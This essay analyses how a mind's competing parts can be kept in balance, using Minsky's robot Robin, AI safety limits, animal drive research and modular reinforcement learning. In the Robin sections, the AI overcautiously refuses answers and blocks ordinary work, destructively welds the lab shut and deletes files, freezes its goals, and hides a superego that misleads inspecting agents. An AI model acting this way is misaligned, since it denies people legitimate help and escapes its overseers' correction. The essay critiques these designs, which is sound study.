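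If Robin's protected condition had been that people can reach the shutdown switch, this check would have stopped it at the first step, when it welded on the plate. The condition that nobody can touch a live wire would not have stopped it, because nobody could touch one while the plate was on. The danger came back only when Brian removed the plate, and Weld and Etzioni's method assumes that only the program changes the world, which they list among the assumptions that still need weakening. The repaired limit therefore has to cover the whole plan and what people are likely to do afterwards, which takes far more knowledge about people than Brian's censor had.

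### The censor takes over

Brian gives the censor priority access to all of Robin's other reasoning abilities. The censor can now see further ahead, so it also has to remove hazards that might hurt someone if neglected. Robin blunts the tools, punches holes in the plastic bags and cuts the electrical cables into short pieces. Since any hard object could be a weapon, it then welds the contents of the lab into a single mass, and finally welds down the welder. The censor has become the dominant part because it has priority over the others and none of them can correct it.

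A few days later, Ben asks Robin what it has discovered about a robbery. Robin won't tell him, because the answer might disappoint him. Ben says he will suffer even more if it doesn't answer. Robin deletes the file that caused the conflict, then others that might cause pain, and then everything, because it can't prove that any file is safe. Lenat's program once had a milder version of this problem. It made a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted, but that rule was one of the first it deleted.

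Much of Robin's trouble comes from the duty to prevent harm, which, like the duty to protect a chess game, has no stopping point. Weld and Etzioni warned that an agent with such a duty might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Their own rules cover only changes that the agent makes itself. Doing nothing never breaks such a rule, so Robin could have kept quiet about the robbery without conflict. But an agent can exploit this limit. In a story from 1947, Asimov imagined a robot that could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to catch it. A repaired duty would cover whatever the robot sets in motion, including what it later fails to stop.

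Ben says that a censor would have to be smarter than whatever it censors. It still doesn't need the power to act. A censor that could only refuse other parts' proposals would never have blunted tools or picked up the welder. The repaired censor can consult everything Robin knows, but it can't start any action.

It could still paralyse Robin by refusing every proposal, and the limit itself would be at fault. Almost any action might hurt someone, so a part that can veto everything and considers only injury will block nearly everything, however carefully Brian words its instructions. Some part has to weigh the harm of blocking an action against the harm of allowing it. Ben points out that most people would rather accept some risk than lose all their freedom.

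Anthropic takes a similar view in the constitution it wrote for its language model, Claude. The constitution contains absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Elsewhere it relies more on judgement, because specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly.

### Instincts copied from a brain

Brian has tried almost every technique he knows. Each one helped in some situations, but Robin always found another way to get stuck. He consults the psychiatrist, Dr Snaresbrook, who says that Robin's trouble resembles Hamlet's. She explains that most people rarely agonise over whether to eat or sleep because older parts of the brain make such decisions for them. She and Brian decide to copy those parts of his brain into Robin, though neither fully understands how the parts work. Robin doesn't need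 thirst, but it gets a version of hunger that responds when its fuel cells run low.

Robin becomes stable. It stops erasing its programs and getting stuck in loops. It learns which actions would hurt it, and then learns to predict which would hurt other people. Brian's explanation is that each agency has learned which others it needs, so if one tries to remove something, several others oppose it.

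This is the most promising safeguard in the story, because it doesn't need an overseer that could itself take over. But it protects parts only in proportion to how much others depend on them. Every agency needs energy, so Hunger has plenty of defenders, but a part that won't be useful for ten years may have none. It also gives the others a reason to resist a part's deletion, but not necessarily its growth. A part could take more and more time without removing anything, and its rivals might not react until they ran short of time. An explicit minimum for each part would solve both problems.

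Parts that depend on one another may also fail together. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky recommends insulating the parts of a large system so that the rest can continue when one breaks down. This is nearly the opposite of making the parts depend on one another, but the two ideas are compatible if Robin has several ways of doing each essential job. The agencies would then defend the job without all depending on the same machinery.

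### Frozen goals and a hidden conscience

Robin is now stable but not very imaginative, and it doesn't invent its own goals. Brian connects its instinct for play to programs that discover new programs. Over a long weekend, Robin has what it describes as the equivalent of 55 years of thought. Then, while deciding which goals to pursue, it stops mid-sentence. It has moved all its goals into memory that it can read but not change, which leaves it with nothing to do. It will talk only if it can afterwards erase what it learns from the conversation.

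Robin is afraid that if it keeps learning, everything that now seems good might come to seem bad. It says that people's basic goals can't change much after childhood, but that it could replace all its programs until nothing of the old Robin was left. In *Self-Models and Self-Consistency*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky repeats that people need some protection from changing too fast, but he also warns that a change is especially dangerous if it rules out all later ones.

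Brian suggests a supervisor that protects Robin's highest goals. Snaresbrook asks what would stop frustrated agents from turning it off. Read-only memory would protect it, but then it couldn't learn, so Brian proposes hiding it. The other agents wouldn't know it existed, and it could mislead any that looked for it. Snaresbrook recognises this as the superego, which in Sigmund Freud's theory is the largely unconscious part of the mind that holds a person to standards absorbed from their parents. Robin's superego would keep its values in almost unchangeable memory and inhibit any agency that went against them.

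The values would come with feelings of pride and shame. Minsky also took this idea seriously outside fiction. In *Attachment and Goals*, he describes a girl named Carol whose mother scolds her. Ordinary failure would teach her a better method, but shame makes her change her goal. Only people a child is attached to can have this effect, so the child's values can change, but neither strangers nor the child alone can easily change them.

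This limit is more careful than frozen memory, but it has loopholes. Snaresbrook remarks that someone might get attached to themselves, which would put them in the same position as the manager that set its own priority. Outsiders can also exploit attachment. *Self-Models and Self-Consistency* describes cults that separate recruits from their families and friends, then supply a leader as a substitute.

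Hiding the superego is a weaker idea. If its values are wrong, the parts that could notice the mistake can't find it. The superego also relies on information from the rest of the mind, which may be false. In *The Conservative Self*, Minsky recalls getting bored and sleepy while working on a problem. He kept going by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, although that kind of problem didn't interest Challenger. If one part of a mind can overcome tiredness with a made-up story, another might get past a superego in the same way. A repaired version would be open to inspection and protected by something other than secrecy.

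There is also little evidence that people have superegos. Brian replies that this is to be expected, since a superego is meant to stay hidden. Snaresbrook objects that Freud was always turning obstacles into support for his theories. Brian's better answer is that a superego might stabilise Robin even if Freud was wrong about people.

### Constraints that change and constraints that don't

In the story, Robin will eventually change any constraint it can. If it can't change a constraint, that part of its mind stops learning, and any mistake in the constraint is permanent.

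In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, a computer designer at IBM, ran into a simple form of this problem with a program he wrote that learned to play checkers. According to Minsky's *Self-Models and Self-Consistency*, the program improved when it played stronger opponents, but playing weak ones made it so much worse that Samuel had to turn its learning off. He eventually let it learn again, but only from records of master-level championship games.

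Minsky suggests another middle way in *Sequences of Teaching-Selves*. A growing mind could keep each new stage from controlling behaviour until tests show it is at least as capable as the stage before. Robin could try new goals in the same way without acting on them.

Both methods need a standard for judging changes. Samuel could trust the championship games because checkers has clear winners. Robin has no comparable record of correct values, and a cleverer version with worse goals could pass a test of ability. If Robin judges changes by its present values, it may reject improvements that don't look like improvements by those values, but if it can revise the standard, it can also lower it.

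Brian and his friends settle on Brian's values as the standard, although he protests that he is obsessive, intolerant and not at all likable. Robin, the robot, says it already has the necessary data from his brain. The chapters end with Robin announcing that, with their permission, it will install the superego itself.

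## How do animals and people keep their drives in balance?

Robin settled down only after its makers copied some older parts of a human brain into it. Real animals depend on similar parts. A healthy rat eats, drinks, sleeps and hides at different times, and rarely lets one of these activities crowd out the others for long. It does this without a timetable or a limit on the hours it spends on each.

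### Taking turns

Animals keep their drives in balance largely through satiety, the weakening of a drive as the animal satisfies it. As an animal burns energy, its hunger grows. When hunger is stronger than the other drives, the animal eats, and the meal lowers its hunger until another drive is stronger. The animal therefore needs no supervisor to take control away from whichever drive is strongest.

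*The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) describes an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape. It calls the urgency of each behaviour its salience. The salience of feeding depends on the animal's energy reserves and on whether food is nearby. The animal should stop feeding when it is full or when another need becomes more pressing. It should also stop when it can't find food, or it might search an empty field until it died of thirst.

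Satiety limits only drives that can be satisfied, as eating satisfies hunger. A promotion may leave an ambitious person just as ambitious as before.

Satiety can also cause problems if it sets in too quickly, as it did for Minsky's imaginary animal, which kept trekking between food and water. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. The usual solution is persistence, in effect a bonus for whatever the animal is already doing.

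Suppose an animal's hunger starts at 10 and its thirst at 9, and each minute of eating or drinking lowers the matching need by 1. If the animal switches whenever the other need is greater, it eats for two minutes, drinks for two, eats for two, and so on, switching nine times before both needs reach zero. If a bonus of 3 is added to whichever need it is currently meeting, it eats for five minutes, drinks for eight, eats for another five and drinks for one, switching only three times.

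With a bonus of 20, the animal would finish all its food before drinking anything. Its fear of a predator would have to rise above 30 to interrupt the first bite, compared with 13 under the smaller bonus. Persistence prevents dithering but risks leaving one drive in control for too long.

Mutual inhibition, which Minsky called cross-exclusion, can supply the bonus. Once a slightly stronger hunger has suppressed thirst, thirst has almost no effect on what the animal does. But the animal is still losing water, so the signal behind thirst keeps rising, while every mouthful of food lowers the signal behind hunger. Eventually hunger can no longer suppress thirst. Thirst then suppresses hunger, and the animal goes to drink.

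Hunger stops controlling behavior because eating reduces it and going without water increases thirst. Without either change, hunger could keep controlling behavior indefinitely.

### Mice with two spouts

Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and drink. Richman, Ticea and colleagues tested this question in 15 mice (*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, 2023). They kept the mice short of food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts within reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. A certain smell meant that both were available, and the mouse got whichever one it licked for first.

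The mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They didn't get stuck, fill up on food or water before starting the other, or alternate regularly as their needs evened out. When they were about equally hungry and thirsty, they repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The run lengths fit a constant chance of about 6 per cent of switching at each choice, which would make the average run about 16 choices long. A mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its hunger and thirst did, although the researchers could measure those needs only indirectly, by how much the mouse went on to eat and drink before it stopped.

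Richman and colleagues also used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. This made the mice more likely to switch to water, but they didn't switch every time. When they did, they tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

Hunger and thirst therefore seem to change the odds that an animal will switch between food and water, without determining exactly when it switches. In the researchers' mathematical model, the brain's state is like a ball that random jolts push around a landscape with two valleys, one for food and one for water. Growing thirst deepens the water valley. The valleys keep the animal pursuing one need for a while, but the jolts will probably end even a strong drive's control of behaviour before long.

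### A central selector

The number of connections needed for mutual inhibition grows much faster than the number of behaviours. If each of n behaviours has to suppress all the others directly, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections. A central selector needs only 2n, because each behaviour has one connection to it and one back. With three behaviours, both designs need six. With twenty, mutual inhibition needs 380 connections and a central selector needs 40. Adding one more behaviour would then take another 40 connections with mutual inhibition and two with a central selector.

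Partly for this reason, Redgrave and colleagues proposed that vertebrates have a central selector in the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. In their account it works like this:

1. Several brain systems send commands towards the muscles at the same time, and copies of these commands go to the basal ganglia. The strength of each signal serves as a bid, stating how urgent the command is in units that all the systems share.
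2. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the brain's movement centres. This blocks every command by default.
3. The strongest bid quiets the output neurons that block its own command. The other commands stay blocked, or the inhibition on them increases.
4. The winning command reaches the muscles. Feedback strengthens its bid, so the animal doesn't start dithering.
5. If a stronger bid arrives, a brief wave of inhibition interrupts the current action and the new command gets through.

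Humphries and Gurney's *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* reviews a 2001 computer model of this process. Among other things, the model showed how the selector could handle many bids at once. Each additional bid raises the general excitation of the output neurons, which could eventually block all the commands. In the model, a feedback loop between two of the structures reduces this excitation as the number of bids rises, so the strongest bid can still get through.

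A selector like this prevents deadlock and keeps an animal from trying to eat and flee at once. It does much less to prevent one drive from dominating, because it frees whichever command has the strongest bid. If hunger's bid were permanently high, the selector would keep choosing food. Redgrave and colleagues recognise that the bids themselves have to produce a sensible division of time. A mammal must groom regularly, for example, even though something else nearly always seems more urgent. The researchers suggest that evolution and learning have adjusted the strength of each bid to allow for this.

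### Does the brain work that way?

Some early evidence fits the account well. When experimenters use a drug to silence output neurons in a rat's basal ganglia, the rat seems unable to resist turning towards anything that touches its whiskers, and bites it if it can. When damage instead keeps the output from falling, the animal hardly moves, and only a particularly strong stimulus will make it start moving.

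Coizet and Ambroggi (2024) write in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* that the basal ganglia are widely accepted to have a role in basic action selection, but how they select is disputed. Two pathways lead from the input side of the basal ganglia to the output neurons. According to *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, an older theory holds that one pathway promotes action and the other prevents it. In a newer theory, one pathway selects the desired action while the other suppresses its competitors, which is closer to what choosing between actions requires.

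Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded 646 output neurons in 17 mice trained to reach through a slit for a food pellet. The neurons did more than pause to let movements through. While 72 per cent slowed down during at least one stage of the task, 88 per cent sped up during at least one. Many did both. A neuron might pause while the mouse reached out and then fire faster as it pulled its paw back.

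The researchers conclude that the pauses release particular movements and the increases suppress others. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, but less of a problem for Redgrave and colleagues, who had already suggested that inhibition might increase on the losing commands. The main revision is that selection extends to the separate parts of a single reach, a much finer scale than a choice between eating and drinking.

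Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, report results that are harder to reconcile with a gate. They trained mice to reach for water and used light to silence the same output area. The mice reached less often and more slowly, and silencing the area for 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a reach. If the output only blocked movements, silencing it should have made reaching easier. Stimulating the area made the mice's movements faster. Ruan and Yin conclude that the output helps to drive and steer a movement throughout. Their stimulation result contradicts an earlier report that such activity impairs reaching.

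Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, also found that the output changes more gradually than a gate would. They recorded the output neurons of rats that ran for several metres and also made forelimb movements of a few centimetres. In both tasks, the neurons' firing mainly followed the position and speed of the movement. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* argues on theoretical grounds that if the output continuously adjusts the activity of other brain areas, it has to be able to rise as well as fall.

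These experiments concern how an animal moves once it is already going for food or water, or running. None made the animal choose between drives, so they are evidence against a simple gate but don't settle whether the basal ganglia decide between hunger and thirst.

Richman and colleagues recorded neurons in the brain during that choice. In each session, about 20 per cent of these neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice before the smell arrived. The informative neurons were spread over many regions, with more of the information in the hypothalamus and midbrain than in the cortex. This pattern looks more like a state of the whole brain than the work of a single selector, although a selector's decision might also spread widely once made. Redgrave and colleagues never claimed that the basal ganglia do all of the brain's selecting. Humphries and Gurney say their model was "flawed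 at the outset" but defend it as useful.

### Why Work can't turn off Sleep

If a selector frees the part with the strongest bid, a part that could change other parts' bids could always win. Work did something similar when it cut Sleep's weight in the example of the person at eleven at night. In *From Pain to Suffering*, another draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) argues that people can't do this at will because "directness would be too dangerous". If Work could turn off hunger, people might starve, and if it could turn off sleep, they would wear out their bodies. Few animals with such abilities would have survived to reproduce, so brains evolved to keep their planning parts from controlling these drives directly.

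People can still influence their drives, but only indirectly. Minsky's fantasy about Professor Challenger is an example, which he explains in *Emotional Exploitation*, a section of the same chapter. Work can't stop Sleep, but Anger can. Work can't start Anger directly either, but it has learned that a certain fantasy will, so it calls up the fantasy and Anger holds off Sleep. Imagined shame can work the same way. A runner who is falling behind might picture the embarrassment of finishing last and keep going despite the pain.

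Minsky's other example is Celia, who is on a diet and sees a thick chocolate cake. She has no direct way to suppress her appetite, so she imagines a friend looking gorgeous in a new bathing suit. She has learned to react to thoughts of her own shape with disgust, and disgust suppresses appetite. The method is risky because she might eat the whole cake if jealousy makes her depressed.

The risk helps make the arrangement safe. Work can't use any indirect route very forcefully, because each one runs through a part with effects of its own. If Minsky's fantasy doesn't make him angry enough, he falls asleep, and if it makes him too angry, he forgets what he was working on. In *The Society of Mind* he adds that people who promise themselves a reward for finishing a job often break the bargain or demand a larger reward.

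This is an argument about what evolution would probably favour, and Minsky offers no experiment to support it. Breathing fits it well, since people who hold their breath until they faint start breathing again. Eating fits less well, because a hunger striker can't turn off hunger but can refuse food until death. The protection keeps the signal on but doesn't always control the action, so hunger gives the striker a reason to reconsider at every meal but can't force them to eat. People have also found more direct ways to control their drives, such as stimulants and drugs that suppress appetite.

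### A reward that never fills the stomach

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) gave rats a way around the usual checks on their drives. They implanted electrodes in the rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a brief current through the electrode when pressed. The rats got no food or other reward for pressing it, but when the electrode was in certain places, particularly the septal area near the middle of the forebrain, they pressed it again and again.

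The rats had little interest in the lever itself. In a later version with a pedal, rats that received no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the box, and then no more than about five times an hour. With the current on, some of Olds's rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour, or more than once a second, and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

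An experiment from a few years later helps to explain why they didn't stop. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) describes rats with electrodes in a part of the hypothalamus that controls feeding. Every rat that started eating when it received the current would also press a lever at a high rate to get it. Depriving the rats of food often made them press much more. Normally a hungry rat eats, and eating makes it less hungry. But pressing the lever put no food in the rats' stomachs, so it couldn't make them full enough to stop.

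In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) made rats choose between brain stimulation and food. The rats had one hour a day to press a lever for food. The experimenters then added a second lever that delivered stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they didn't get enough food to live on, while rats with electrodes in the septal area kept eating.

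This was a severe test because the rats had only one hour to divide between the two levers. A rat with food available all day could press thousands of times and still have time to eat. But the hypothalamic rats do meet the definition of dominance, because one source of reward took most of their time and their growing need for food did not correct this.

### Bargaining with tomorrow

A quick reward can win over a larger one even without an electrode. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has spent much of his career studying why people give in to temptations they had sensibly decided to resist. His book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) also treats the mind as a set of competing interests. In his account, the interests are separated by time, so a person's interests at noon can conflict with the same person's interests at eleven at night.

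Economists usually assume that a reward loses a fixed percentage of its value for each hour or day of delay, which they call exponential discounting. Ainslie argues that people and other animals naturally discount hyperbolically, which means dividing the reward by something close to the delay:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The constant k measures impatience. A hyperbolic curve is very steep when a reward is close and nearly flat when it is far away. Suppose someone can watch an extra hour of television at 11 pm, worth 10, or go to bed and be well rested at 8 am, worth 60. If k is 1 and she measures delay in hours, the two options have these values:

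| Time of decision | Television at 11 pm | Being rested at 8 am |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.83 | 2.86 |
| 10 pm | 5.00 | 5.45 |
| 11 pm | 10.00 | 6.00 |

At noon she prefers an early night by more than three to one. Her preference reverses at about 10:12 p.m., and by eleven she wants to watch television. She has learned nothing new, and neither reward has changed. If she discounted exponentially, by 10 per cent an hour, being rested would be worth 7.3 and television 3.1 at noon, and 23.2 and 10 at eleven. The ratio would be the same at any hour, so her preference would never reverse.

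Pitis's agent, which kept putting off work until tomorrow, had a similar problem because its two parts discounted future rewards at different rates. In Ainslie's account, a single discount curve is enough to cause the problem in one person.

The more traditional explanation is that the sight or smell of something sets off an appetite that overwhelms a steady, rational self. That surely happens too, and a reversal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Ainslie relies on experiments in which people and animals discount hyperbolically even when there is no sudden appetite to explain it.

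At noon, she could protect her plan by giving the television's power cable to a neighbour. Ainslie is more interested in what she can do without outside help. He suggests a personal rule, such as always going to bed at eleven. The rule works if she treats tonight's choice as evidence of what she will do on later nights. If she breaks it now, she has less reason to expect to keep it tomorrow, so she is choosing between a long series of television hours and a long series of good mornings, rather than one of each.

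Even at eleven, she goes to bed if she expects to make the same choice every night for the next eight nights. The discounted values then add up to 11.1 for television and 11.3 for being rested. Over seven nights, television still comes out slightly ahead. The later nights favor being rested because their rewards are all far enough away for her to judge them by size.

Ainslie compares this to bargaining between people who will have to deal with each other again. Each night's self keeps the agreement because it wants later selves to keep it too. This is one possible way to enforce contracts inside a mind, and it resembles Ngo's suggestion about earlier and later selves. But the agreement is fragile because it relies on what she expects of herself. If she decides that tonight is a special occasion, she can watch television without giving up hope for tomorrow, but she may make another exception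 the next evening.

The best protection against such excuses is a rule with no exceptions, but Ainslie warns that this can become a problem too. People often keep a rule that is easy to check, such as never eating dessert, longer than a more sensible one, such as eating dessert when it is worth it. A person may then care more about keeping the rule than about the good it was supposed to do. She might leave a close friend's wedding early to be in bed by eleven, because even a good exception could set a precedent. A single lapse can also do disproportionate damage because it leads her to expect many more, and this gives her a reason not to notice her lapses.

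Taken far enough, this is compulsive behaviour. In trying not to become the drifter in Minsky's story, a person may turn into the fanatic.

### Protectors

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, by Kaj Sotala, describes another way self-protection can become rigid. It draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a family of parts. In this model, some parts are protectors, which try to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly wrong and can overrule the part that makes ordinary plans.

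Sotala's example is Eric, who learns as a child that it is unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each new protector deals with damage an earlier one caused, much as Brian kept adding rules to Robin. Sotala suggests that a protector can relax if the person revisits the original memory and finds that the danger has passed.

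This is a model, and it is not established that brains work this way. Eric is an illustration, and ordinary habits and fears might explain his behaviour just as well, without a protector for each problem. But the model could explain why people keep doing things they know are bad for them: a part with a strong veto still expects the alternative to be worse.

### One learner for each need

Researchers can compare separate drives with a single drive more easily in a simulation than in an animal, because they can program both versions. Zack Dulberg and colleagues did this in 2022 and extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), published in PNAS. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with different resources in different places. Each agent had several bodily needs, such as food and water, and had to keep its supply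 of each close to a target level as it ran down.

One kind of agent had a single learner, with one reward that combined all the needs. The other had a separate learner for each need, rewarded only for meeting that need. It chose actions by adding up the learners' Q-values, the same rule used in the earlier example where the invented person went to bed at eleven.

The agents with separate learners kept their needs in better balance and depended less on deliberate randomness. A learning program normally has to try some actions at random, or it may never discover anything better than what it already does. With separate learners, much of this exploration happened without added randomness. When the agent crossed the grid because it was short of water, the learner responsible for food also learned what was there. These agents coped better when the environment changed, and their advantage grew as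 the researchers added more needs.

This experiment gives some support to Byrnes's argument that one reward signal can't teach everything, although a small grid world is very different from an animal or a modern AI system. It also provides little evidence about whether one part could take control, because the learners all had needs of the same form, which made their Q-values roughly comparable from the start, and none of them could change the rule that added those values together.

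## How can the parts' demands be compared?

The simulated agents in the last experiment could safely add up their learners' Q-values because all the learners had needs of the same form. A designer usually can't rely on that. One programmer may give a part a reward of 1 for success, and another may give a different part 100. Either choice works when the part acts alone, but if one agent adds up both parts' Q-values, the second part can outweigh the first just because its rewards are on a larger scale.

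Most agents built from several learners use the additive rule, which takes the action with the highest total Q-value. With n parts, the total for an action a is:

total(a) = Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + … + Qₙ(a)

The person at eleven at night followed this rule and stayed at the desk once Work's numbers were ten times larger. An example with only two parts and two actions shows why more clearly.

### The rabbit and the wolf

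Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, imagines a rabbit with a wolf immediately to its right and food just beyond the wolf. One part of the rabbit, FindFood, takes account only of the food. The other, AvoidWolf, takes account only of the wolf. FindFood gets 1 for eating and −0.1 for each step without food, and a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value. Going right is therefore worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 to FindFood, while going left, which delays the meal, is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. The same method gives AvoidWolf's values:

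| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Total with FindFood's values times ten | 7.60 | 7.15 |

The rabbit goes left at first and survives. With FindFood's values multiplied by ten, it goes right and the wolf eats it. (The thesis prints 0.72 where the table has 0.62, a slip that affects neither choice.)

A part's influence depends on the gaps between the values it gives the options. FindFood favours right by 0.18 and AvoidWolf favours left by 1.35, so multiplying FindFood's values by more than 7.5 would give it the larger gap. Adding 1,000 to both of FindFood's values would change nothing, because the totals for left and right would rise by the same amount.

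The preferences of parts such as FindFood and AvoidWolf don't determine the right multiplier. If someone ranks gambles by expected utility, multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the ranking. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that her choice matters twice as much to her as his does to him.

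Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the problem in a simulated world of five squares by five. The rabbit moves one square at a time. When it eats, new food appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches it, it starts again in a new place. A single learner would face 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, wolf and food. FindFood and AvoidWolf face only 625 each, because each ignores something. These are the rewards at each step, along with the score that the researchers used to judge the rabbit as a whole:

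| | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The wolf catches the rabbit | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The researchers then multiplied all of AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, as if a programmer had replaced it with someone else's version. At regular points during training, they paused learning and measured the rabbit's average score per step over 1,000 trials. Under the additive rule, the rabbit with the rescaled rewards settled at a lower score than the original rabbit. The researchers plot the fall as a curve but give no figure for it. They had expected such a rabbit to follow AvoidWolf and almost entirely neglect its food, although neither the wolf nor the rabbit's need for food had changed.

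### An arbiter with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, replaces the addition with an arbiter that learns which part to obey. At each step:

1. The arbiter chooses a part, based on the present situation.
2. That part's favourite action becomes the rabbit's action.
3. The arbiter gets a reward of its own, which here is the score in the table, and updates its estimate of how well things go when that part is in charge in that situation.
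4. Both parts update their Q-values from their own rewards, whichever of them was in charge.

Arbi-Q uses only a part's highest-valued action, which stays the same if all the part's values are multiplied by ten. Simpkins calculates that when the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food, the arbiter assigns a value of 0.95 to obeying AvoidWolf and 0.5 to obeying FindFood. Both values are in the arbiter's units, so FindFood's units make no difference.

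With the original rewards, Arbi-Q scored similarly to the additive rule, and its scores did not fall after the tenfold rescaling. Arbi-Q had an advantage because its arbiter trained on the same score the researchers used to judge it, while the additive rabbit never received that score. This makes the two methods' scores hard to compare directly, but it matters less for the main finding, which comes from comparing each method with itself before and after the rescaling.

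The drawback is that someone has to write a separate reward for the whole agent. The parts' own numbers couldn't be used to compare their demands, so that person makes the comparison by deciding that a meal is worth 1, an uneventful step 0.5 and being eaten 0. To choose the reward, Simpkins and Isbell suggest asking what the rabbit eats and avoids wolves for, which is to live longer, or thinking of the score in a video game. They say food may be more important to some rabbits than to others. They accept an arbiter with this much power partly because a theorem about voting rules out an ideal way of combining the parts' preferences.

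Arbi-Q also misses compromises. Suppose one path is the safest, another is the quickest way to the food, and a third is nearly as safe as the first and nearly as quick as the second. Neither part ranks the third path first, so the rabbit will choose it only by accident while exploring.

In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Gupta, Anand and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they retested both methods with neural networks in a rabbit world, a racing game and the arcade game Qbert. Arbi-Q was again unaffected by the parts' reward scales, but it learned slowly and settled on mediocre behaviour. In their rabbit world, the predator is nearly always close behind. The rabbit ignores it and may die when the food part is in charge, but collects no food if the predator part is always in charge. They also noticed that the two graphs in the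 2019 paper have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q had needed far more training than the additive rule.

Gupta and colleagues' own arbiter gives each part a weight between 0 and 1, which can differ from one situation to the next, and adds the weighted Q-values, so it can still choose compromises between the parts. It performed well in the rabbit world under all five sets of reward scales they tried, but it learns its weights from a separately written reward. They also searched for reward scales that would suit the plain additive rule, but in Qbert that rule did badly even with the scales they chose. They think this is because a part's importance changes during the game, which no fixed scale can reflect.

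### Giving every part the same range

A designer who doesn't want to write an overall reward could try to put the parts on a common scale. The simplest method gives each part's worst option 0 and its best option 1, and places the others in proportion between them. For the person at eleven at night, the results are:

| | Eat | Go to bed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
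| Work | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Multiplying Work's original numbers by ten now has no effect, as the designer wanted. But the person eats instead of going to bed, because Hunger's original numbers ran only from 1 to 4 and Sleep's from 0 to 7, and the rescaling made both ranges equal. The original numbers don't show why Hunger's range was narrower. Hunger may have been only mild, in which case a snack now matters as much as a night's sleep. Or Hunger may have been using larger units than Sleep, so that each of its points stood for more, in which case the rescaling corrected a mistake.

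The rabbit does worse because FindFood's gap of 0.18 and AvoidWolf's gap of 1.35 both become 1, so left and right tie. A third part with a slight preference for the view on the right would then send the rabbit into the wolf. With only two options, this method is a majority vote, so two parts with trivial preferences can outvote one that is trying to keep the rabbit alive.

It also rewards a part for exaggerating. In the table, Sleep gives 0.29 to eating, and eating wins by 0.04. If Sleep reported 0 for eating, the total for eating would fall to 1.00 and the person would go to bed. If every part gave 0 to everything but its favourite, all three totals would be 1, and the numbers would not show how strongly any part wanted anything. A learning part that can adjust its reports could learn to exaggerate, just as Work could learn to lower Sleep's weight. Other ways of rescaling have the same problem.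 According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no method that respects the parts' unanimous preferences is immune to lying, unless it simply obeys one part.

Another difficulty is choosing which options to include when measuring the range. Both examples rescale for each decision. *Statistical normalization methods* shows that an agent which does this can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate choices, which leaves it open to a money pump. The alternative is to fix each part's scale once, over all the situations it might face, but then rare disasters greatly affect the scale. If Sleep's worst possible outcome is death from exhaustion, at −1,000, and its best is 7, tonight's gap of 7 between bed and desk shrinks to about 0.007. A part with nothing terrible to fear would keep its everyday influence, which seems backwards.

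The choice of the best and worst options as the fixed points is disputed. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other methods look just as fair, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the gap between the average option and the best one. *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours equalising the variance, which measures how widely a part's values spread around their average.

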